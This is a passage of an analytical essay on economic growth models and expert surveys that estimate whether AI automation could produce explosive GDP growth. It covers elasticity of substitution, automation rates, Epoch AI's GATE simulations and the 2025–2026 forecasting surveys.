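Growth has slowed for long periods before. In Kremer's table, population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, then more slowly for over a thousand years, and passed its old rate only after the year 1000. A random pause like that would be weak evidence about the long-run trend, but the recent slowdown has a known cause. It began after rising incomes stopped producing more people, as the theory predicts, and has no reason to end by itself. The misses are therefore strong evidence against explosive growth by the 2040s as a simple continuation of the trend. They are much weaker evidence against a later acceleration with a new cause, because the equation failed after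 one of the causes behind it had disappeared.

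## Models in which automation drives growth

For growth to accelerate again, some input other than population would have to grow with output, and several economists have proposed AI. Their models derive growth from a mechanism instead of a long historical record or a panel's judgment, so economists can use them to describe an economy that nobody has seen. The results depend on a few numbers, and nobody has measured some of the most important ones.

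### When machines can do workers' jobs

A standard growth model makes output Y from capital K (machines, buildings and software), labor L and the level of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

With α at 0.35, capital's average share of US business income since 1950, doubling capital alone raises output by only 27%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone can't keep an economy growing. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but a firm can't build more workers the way it can build more machines.

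AI that could do any job would remove this limit. If machines can fully replace workers, output depends only on technology and the stock of machines:

Y = A × K

Each extra machine then adds as much output as the one before. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Output then grows by 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05) without any new inventions. If productivity (A) also rises as the economy grows, the growth rate increases over time.

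That requires new ideas to keep coming even as they get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use a United States estimate which implies that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%. If capital and research spending both rise by 1%, output gains 0.32% from better technology and α% from extra capital. Today the total is about 0.67%, so the feedback fades unless the number of people grows too. With full automation, α is 1 and the total is 1.32%, so each round of investment raises output enough to fund a larger one, and growth accelerates. The total reaches the break-even level of 1% when α is 0.68, well below 1.

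The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such results follow trivially from assuming that returns don't diminish. That objection is too strong, since the feedback works for any α above 0.68. The paper makes a better objection to the value of 0.32, which it expects to fall toward zero without major breakthroughs. If it did, even full automation would give only steady growth. The estimate of 0.32 comes from human researchers in an economy growing about 2% a year, so it is weak evidence about billions of artificial researchers.

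Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap machine workers must be for growth to pass 30% a year with no technological progress at all. The cost of building one has to be below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, they estimate the cost at $15,000, and a saving rate of 20% is enough. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power makes the cost ten times larger, and explosive growth then looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. They expect those prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

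### From a mechanism to a probability

Davidson argues that AI workers would restore the feedback that growing populations once provided, because extra output would buy more AI workers. Davidson also found that growth theorists struggle to explain why growth would be steady. In most of their models, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that a growing population, and with it a growing number of researchers, sustained modern growth. If so, growth without advanced AI should slow, because population growth is slowing.

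Davidson estimates a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. This comes from multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then makes growth explosive. For the first probability, Davidson drew on very different estimates of the chance that AI can do people's work by 2080, including about 15% from Davidson's own earlier study, 30% or 60% from a survey of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, and 70% from Cotra. AI progress since 2021 has done more to change the first probability than the second. Someone who now puts the first at 80% and leaves the second at one-third gets 27%.

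Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. In their introduction, they give the same odds without this condition. The two estimates would be consistent only if such AI were nearly certain to arrive. Their arguments support the conditional estimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth even odds, although they reject all nine objections they consider. They judge five of them unlikely to prevent it, including regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI reliable, and the other four very unlikely. Together, though, these small chances can be substantial. If each of the five had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth and each of the four a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that at least one would prevent it would be about 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to hold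 or fail together, which lowers this figure.

On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s until their repeal in the 1840s. But England was eager to use the technology itself and was only trying to keep it from spreading abroad. A government that feared AI might also restrict its use at home.

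### How a few slow tasks limit output

The strongest reason to expect less growth is that production needs many tasks, and a great deal of one can't make up for a lack of another. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, production needs its tasks in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output unlimited.

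At an elasticity of 0.5 the arithmetic is simple. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for 90% of costs. Let a be the amount of work done on those tasks and b the amount done on the rest, both relative to today. Then

output = 1 / (0.9/a + 0.1/b)

Today a and b are both 1, and so is output. If a rises tenfold, output rises 5.3-fold, and if a rises a hundredfold, output rises 9.2-fold. As a grows without limit, 0.9/a approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.1, so progress on the automated tasks alone cannot raise output above ten times today's level.

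A tenfold rise adds about 8 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over 30 years, and about 0.8 points if it is spread over 280 years. It would add more than 30 points only if it happened in less than nine years. An economist who expected such a rise before 2300 could still expect average growth below 3% a year.

This example assumes that b doesn't change, so the workers whose jobs the machines take over do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let all the released workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. Ten times as much work then goes into the scarce 10% of tasks, and output rises a hundredfold. The table shows how the rise in output varies with this assumption and with the elasticity.

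| Elasticity | Released workers and equipment | Output multiplies by | Added growth per year over 30 years | Added growth per year over 280 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay idle | 2.7 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | Move to remaining tasks | 27 | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | Stay idle | 10 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | Move to remaining tasks | 100 | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | Stay idle | 215 | 19.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | Move to remaining tasks | 2,154 | 29.2% | 2.8% |

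Some people would move and others couldn't, so the truth probably lies between the two rows in each pair. In every row, growth falls back after the transition because automation stops at 90%. Aghion, Jones and Jones had made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, as Davidson summarizes it, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily, and keeping growth high requires continually automating more tasks.

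### Measuring the weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use US data to estimate how much such tasks, which they call weak links, hold back growth. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Published estimates for capital and labor as a whole are mostly somewhat higher, but they also reflect firms' ability to shift tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. This counts against the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from the capital–labor estimates, and against their view that values below one-third are perhaps implausible.

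A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper, so the decline is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much GDP would rise if productivity became unlimited in particular kinds of work. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. If cognitive work that can be done remotely accounts for a third of GDP, unlimited productivity in all of it would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 20% at 0.3. These are the cautious versions of the calculation, which assume that nobody moves to other work.

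To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, businesses automated about 2% of the tasks that people were still doing. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

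These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate were half that estimate, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. The authors call their numbers preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

The automation rate nevertheless helps explain why growth has been so steady. At 2% a year, it takes about 115 years to automate nine-tenths of the tasks that people still do. In the table, automating that share brings a 27-fold gain at an elasticity of 0.3 if people move to the remaining tasks, which is 2.9% a year over 115 years. Automation at its historical pace already produces growth of roughly this size, so AI would have to automate tasks faster than before to raise growth.

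### How slowly can growth explode?

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this version becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed revised figures in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

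The slow version is less reassuring than its first decades suggest. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, the outcome depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. Growth explodes if this feedback is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below. Jones and Tonetti calculate 0.95 for the slow version, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though the economy would approach that rate very slowly. They also give a shortcut formula:

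feedback ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / 3%

With an automation rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, the result is about 1. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 increases the result to 1.3, and growth explodes. So an elasticity well within the range of estimates greatly changes the long-run outcome, even though AI in this version automates work no faster than earlier technology did.

Critics have mostly challenged the automation rate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should do general work about as well as people by around 2030. The post reports that Jones and Tonetti have since lowered their elasticity to 0.2, but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labor. This is correct within the model, so the disagreement is about when robots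 will be able to do the remaining human work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, while firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. It also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can expand. Both changes would speed up growth, but neither would help with tasks that customers or the law reserve for people.

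### Epoch AI's simulations

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, includes the computing behind AI. Investment pays for chips and for better hardware and software. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. The extra output then funds more investment. The model assumes a single planner who chooses investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time, and it leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

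In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in their standard simulation can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. In a more cautious version, investors are unsure how far AI can advance, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is then 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

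Partial automation can raise output a lot even when the remaining tasks are a bottleneck. At GATE's standard elasticity of about 0.6, output would rise about 2.5-fold if machines could do unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and everyone moved to the rest. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20% a year. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the same change would still add about 11% a year. Much of GATE's rapid growth therefore seems to come from how fast it automates tasks, and no historical series supports that speed.

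That speed depends on enormous investment. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and growth reaches 23% in 2027 in the standard simulation. Potlogea and Ho call this growth extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why the planner invests so much more than real investors do, and suggest that the world may be investing too little. But the difference may also mean that GATE leaves out obstacles that investors see. GATE is better evidence about what would follow from very rapid automation than about whether such automation will happen.

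### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three shorter-range scenarios in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5, although Charles Jones chose 0.3 in his work with Tonetti. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

In the modest scenario, AI makes US GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, and in the substantial scenario it makes GDP 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would otherwise be and is growing 15% a year, labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

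Even the extreme scenario reaches only half the threshold for explosive growth, but two of the model's assumptions limit its growth. The first is that AI affects only cognitive work, with no rapid progress in robots. The second is that physical tasks limit research, so AI's help with new ideas raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030. The authors think this estimate is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the ways in which research and automation reinforce each other. Growth of 15% in this model comes from handing tasks over to AI quickly, and it would fade when that slowed. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because robots could change the results.

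### Are there early signs?

If growth were about to accelerate sharply, existing statistics might already show signs of it. In 2021, William Nordhaus, one of the economists who ran the 2018 survey, published a set of tests for an approaching "singularity" and did not find those signs. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades, but not as evidence about later in the century.

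In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation eventually raises capital's share of income to 100%. Their newer data put that share at 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. The increase is in the direction the model predicts, but the share of income paid to computers has declined, which suggests that computing isn't the cause. The pace of automation has also slowed slightly since 2000. All these series end by 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

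### Physical limits over centuries

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,100 times as much energy as people use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. The physical limit on computation is much further away and would allow about 10^17 simulated workers, more than ten million for every person alive.

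If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would grow 1,100-fold, the most there is room for, in about 350 years at 2% annual growth, 160 years at 4.4%, and 27 years at 30%. Energy therefore limits how long explosive growth can last, but does not rule out a decade or two of it.

If income per person grew steadily at 4.4% a year, the RFF panel's 99th percentile, it would be 172,000 times as high by 2300. Even with a population of today's size, staying within the same energy limit would require more than 150 times as much output from each unit of energy. This isn't impossible, because people could value new things that need little energy, but it makes the highest long-run growth rates harder to believe. A short boom followed by slow growth would not raise this problem.

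### Which numbers decide the outcome

| Quantity | What it decides | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | How much the scarcest tasks limit output | Indirect evidence only; capital–labor estimates mostly run from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Automation rate | Whether gains arrive over years or centuries | About 2% of remaining tasks a year in US business and 4% in computer manufacturing, as estimated by ChatGPT |
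| Returns to research | Whether growth accelerates after full automation | About 0.32 for human researchers in the United States |
| Cost of a machine worker | How fast the AI workforce can grow | Uncertain at least tenfold for computing; robot bodies cost extra |
| Share of tasks that always need people | Whether growth ends in a plateau or an explosion | No measurement; Jones and Tonetti simply try different values |

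The share of tasks that will always need people matters most for a forecast to 2300, and past growth provides almost no evidence about it. In their slow simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which that share is 3% with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth ends up near zero in the first case and explosive in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

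## Surveys of 2025 and 2026 that ask about AI directly

Growth models can show what would follow from a given kind of AI, but people must still judge whether that AI will arrive and how quickly firms will use it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and thirteen co-authors put both questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public.

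Respondents spent about eight hours on the questions, compared with two hours for RFF's interviews, and explained their answers in writing. The team invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% of them finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from the team's list of prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates, and the group was younger and more European than the people invited. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists. This lowered one of the main results, the economists' forecast of growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

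### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. An AI system counted as able to do a task only if it could do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Helps run labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or even days |
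| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all that take up to 5 days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slower than people | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

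Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each description as the closest match. AI specialists gave the rapid scenario 16.1% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The descriptions cover only what AI can do, so respondents' growth forecasts had to account for laws, habits or slow-moving firms that could keep people from using it.

These probabilities may already be out of date. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of economists, computer scientists and AI professionals who answer monthly surveys, considered the same scenarios. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the other sample. The two groups are made up of different people, so news about AI may explain only part of the gap.

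### Growth with and without rapid progress

The team asked about growth in total US GDP over two five-year periods. The table gives the median answers, in percent a year. "Overall" forecasts reflect everything a respondent believes, including how likely each scenario is.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049, if rapid |
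|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth matches recent years, but it is about a percentage point above the two other long-term projections the team found for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%. Most of these economists therefore seem to expect some lasting gain from AI.

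Growth of 3.5% would also be faster per person than the postwar boom if the population is barely growing by the late 2040s. US GDP grew 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing much faster then, and GDP per person rose only about 2.5% a year. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They expect output per hour to grow 4% a year.

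Even so, the typical forecast falls well short of any definition of transformative AI. The economists expect total factor productivity to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. That is a little over twice its historical average, but the threshold in the research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal is three to five times that average. Karger and Kuusela note that no group forecast anything close to a tenfold rise in growth, to around 30%.

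### How much faster growth could be

Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI specialists gave a median of 10% or more for 2045–2049, so they consider double-digit growth at least as likely as not. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile at 10% or higher.

To combine these views, the team fitted a normal curve to each person's three percentiles and averaged the probabilities, which preserves disagreement as RFF's method did. If progress is rapid, the pooled forecasts put the chance of growth above 10% in 2045–2049 at 5.0% for economists, 5.6% for superforecasters and 10.4% for AI specialists. The specialists' figure is probably too low, because if a quarter of them see at least even odds of such growth, they alone should contribute about 12.5%. The team capped extreme forecasts at 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating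 the results, which may have removed some of this probability. Because of the cap, the pooled curves also cannot distinguish 11% growth from 30%.

One of the team's checks could have discouraged forecasts of explosive growth. To catch typing errors, the team flagged any median growth forecast below −2% or above 30% and invited the expert to reconsider it. Davidson's definition of explosive growth also starts at 30%. But respondents could keep a flagged answer, and all the team's consistency checks together lowered the economists' rapid forecast for 2025–2029 only from 3.5% to 3.3%. The typical forecast was so far below 30% that this check can't be why it was low.

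The survey also treated catastrophe differently than RFF's survey did. The instructions told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would end, and a few did so for their 10th percentile. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AI reaches human-level general intelligence. RFF's researchers had dropped an economist who gave such answers, but Karger and Kuusela's team kept them. However, a few extreme values hardly move a median, and the pooled curves combine all outcomes below zero. The published growth figures therefore provide little more information about catastrophe than RFF's do.

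### Why the economists expect so little acceleration

The most common explanation was delay. The economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Karger and Kuusela report that others mentioned the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Some economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

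Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2025–2029 better than those for 2045–2049. The later period begins fifteen years after the rapid scenario, and a technology that takes two to four decades to spread should have some of its largest effects around then. One economist argued that AI would spread faster than electricity because most firms can rent it through the cloud, and that its main effects would be over by 2050. Expectations of both slow and fast adoption thus led to modest forecasts for the same years.

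Aging, trade wars, falling immigration and climate change were also common reasons for caution. These would hold back growth whether AI progress is fast or slow, so they help explain why the overall forecast is low, but not why the economists' median for 2045–2049 is only 1.5 points higher in the rapid scenario (3.5%) than in the slow one (2.0%).

Some respondents also seem to have assumed a milder version of the rapid scenario. According to Karger and Kuusela, those who departed from its wording usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This matters a lot if physical tasks limit growth, as many growth models suggest. For these respondents, 3.5% would be a forecast for a world with excellent software but less capable robots than the scenario describes.

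Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh any demographic or political obstacle. In the rapid scenario, about 23% of the economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. They seem to imagine an economy in which machines take over much of the work, while the others imagine one in which machines mainly help people do it.

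The forecasting website may also have made respondents more cautious. It prominently displayed past growth, as the climate surveys had, and Karger and Kuusela suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on that information.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists fourteen estimates by economists of AI's effect on growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people.

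Karger and Kuusela tested this claim by dividing the variance of their respondents' forecasts into parts. In an invented example of the method, two of four forecasters expect 3% growth if AI progress isn't rapid, and the other two expect 1%. In each pair, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other 10%. All four agree on how much rapid progress would add to growth. Within each scenario, each forecaster's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

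Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress contributes the variance of the four probabilities (0.1², or 0.01) times the square of what rapid progress adds to growth. This contribution is 0.01 if rapid progress adds 1 point and 2.56 if it adds 16 points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario contributes 1 in both cases, because each forecaster is 1 point from the average. The table gives all four parts as shares of the total variance, next to the real economists' forecasts for 2025–2029.

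| Source of variance | Example, rapid progress adds 1 point | Example, rapid progress adds 16 points | Real economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 77.5% | 8.7% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 2.9% | 83.6% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress | 0.2% | 5.6% | 0.3% |

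Differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the total variance in the real forecasts. Nearly all of that is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, not disagreement between economists. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress makes up only 0.3% of the total, compared with 16.1% for disagreement about growth within a scenario. By this measure, the pace of AI accounts for only about 2% of the economists' disagreement. In the AI specialists' forecasts for the same years, the two shares are 0.5% and 14.3%.

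The example also shows why the result isn't conclusive. The four forecasters disagree about AI equally in both columns, but this leads to much larger differences between their growth forecasts when AI has a large effect on growth. The published shares imply that the surveyed economists expect rapid progress to add only about 1 point to growth in 2025–2029. If they expected it to add about 7 points, and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large.

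The team's grouping of the scenarios also makes AI's share look smaller. The team combined the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists differed widely over which was more likely. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. The calculation counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Correcting this might move 1% or 2% of the total variance from economics to AI, but it would probably not change the conclusion, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2025–2029 are only 0.6 percentage points apart.

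A simpler comparison supports Karger and Kuusela. The economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance had a median overall growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2% for the others. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group's median was 3.3% and the second's was 3.5%. In this sample, the economists who thought rapid progress more likely did not expect it to have a larger effect in its first years.

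Cunningham's list, however, consists mostly of studies that make their own assumptions about AI. The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut labor costs by 27% on each. He estimates that this will raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. Korinek and Suh get growth of about 18% a year by assuming that AI can do all work within twenty years. Studies with such different assumptions about AI will disagree about growth even if they use the same economic model. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

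But the assumptions about AI explain only part of the gap. If AI affected every task instead of 4.6% of them, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year. If it also cut labor costs on those tasks to zero, the gain would be about 57%, or 4.6% a year. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula is an approximation for small changes. Reaching 18% would take a different assumption about the economy as well as better AI, such as that machines help produce more machines.

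The list also exaggerates how far people's beliefs differ, because some of its entries are scenarios or model results that nobody offered as a forecast. The highest, 30%, comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, and Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years.

The two conclusions can therefore both be right about different groups. The economists in the survey disagree mostly about how an economy would respond to AI, while much of the disagreement between Acemoglu and someone who expects machines to do all work within twenty years is about AI progress. Karger and Kuusela accept that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI progress, which some people in the industry hold.

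### The panel's forecasts in summer 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The panel again considered rapid AI progress by 2030, but this time forecast growth for advanced economies as a whole and for emerging and developing economies.

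Advanced economies have grown about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow 5% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Emerging economies grew 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects close to 6% in 2050 and sees the same chance of at least 11%. These medians would put world growth between 5% and 6%, perhaps double its recent pace. That is about a fifth of the threshold for explosive growth.

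The expected gain is smaller in poorer countries, although they have more room to catch up. Some respondents argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so workers in poor countries could no longer move into more productive jobs through factory work. If they are right, AI could speed up growth in the most advanced economies while slowing the catch-up growth that has recently raised world growth.

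Five percent is well above the 3.5% that Karger and Kuusela's economists gave for the United States, and much of the difference comes from who answered. When the panel forecast US growth in February, economists made up only 23% of the experts who answered, and their median for the late 2040s with rapid progress was 4%, compared with 5% for the whole panel. Since the panel's median was already 5% in February, the difference doesn't mean that experts changed their minds in the spring of 2026.

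### What conditional questions add

Many surveys of economists do not ask for numbers, so an economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth and one who expects it to add ten could give the same answer. The Clark Center asked leading US economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that 54% of 94 economists in an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries within a decade.

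Numerical forecasts that assume a particular kind of AI are more useful, partly because readers can update them. The economists surveyed by Karger and Kuusela gave median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting these by the average probabilities assigned to the scenarios gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall forecast. If a reader raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and reduces the other two in proportion, the weighted forecast rises to 2.8%. So even if these economists came to think rapid progress much more likely, their growth forecast for this decade would change little unless they also changed their minds about how AI affects the economy.

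Conditional questions also show possibilities that an ordinary forecast leaves out. In February, the panel's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance. In the summer, the median expert said that if rapid progress happened, there was a 10% chance of growth of at least 10%. Together these imply roughly a 2% chance of double-digit growth in advanced economies in 2050. That chance is too small to show up in a forecast that gives only the overall 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

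The superforecasters' answers show how this happens. They gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and, if it occurs, gave growth above 10% in the late 2040s a 5.6% chance. Multiplying these gives about a 0.7% chance of both. The curves fitted to their overall forecasts give such growth only a 0.4% chance, but its overall chance can't be lower than its chance of occurring alongside rapid progress. Multiplying group averages is imprecise, but the normal curve's thin tail probably also contributes to the mismatch.

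Karger and Kuusela point out that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. It might have more investment, for example, or fewer wars that interrupt the supply of chips. The difference between the forecasts for the two scenarios would then include the effects of those conditions as well as the effect of AI progress.

### The gap between 2030 and 2050

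The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the later forecasts are for 2045–2049, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about how AI would develop in between. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario, though sooner in some than in others. For someone with that view, the forecasts for slow and rapid progress both assume very powerful AI. The difference between them reflects the effect of having it earlier, which may be much smaller than the effect of having it at all.

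The AI specialists' answers partly fit this reading. Their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 is 2.6% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 4.0% if it is moderate and 5.3% if it is rapid. Their forecast for the moderate scenario is higher than the economists' forecast for the rapid one. Some of the specialists probably expect AI to keep improving quickly after a moderate start.

This also weakens the analysis of disagreement for the later period. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about AI in 2045, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a dispute about economics. The figures for 2025–2029 are a more reliable guide to the source of disagreement.

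The survey's five-year periods create another gap. A short period can capture a burst of growth that the climate surveys' long averages would dilute, but only if the burst falls within that period. If growth reached 15% a year from 2035 to 2039 and then returned to normal, the economy would double in those five years, but neither of the survey's periods would include them. One respondent raised this problem, writing that if the main wave of adoption came in 2040–2045, growth in the following five years would probably be much lower.

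Neither survey asked about growth after 2050, so an economist who expects AI to take over most human work in 2070 could not have reflected that in a growth forecast. The climate surveys cover those years but have no questions about AI, so no survey yet covers both AI and growth after 2050.

### What GDP may leave out

All these forecasts concern measured GDP, and AI could change the economy in ways that show up in GDP late or not at all. In a comment for the Clark Center, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago wrote that official figures would probably understate the productivity gains from AI at first and overstate them later. James Stock, who helped create the statistical model behind the RFF-SPs, answered about national income, which includes company profits, and was less sure whether AI would raise personal income.

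Services that people value far above their price are even harder to count. In the panel's summer wave, the median expert estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. If progress is rapid, the estimate rises to $1,500 a month by 2030, or $18,000 a year, which is more than a fifth of the median US household income in 2023. GDP includes only what users and advertisers pay. However, the average depends heavily on a minority who would demand very large sums, and the amount people say they would need to give something up is a poor guide to what they could spend elsewhere.

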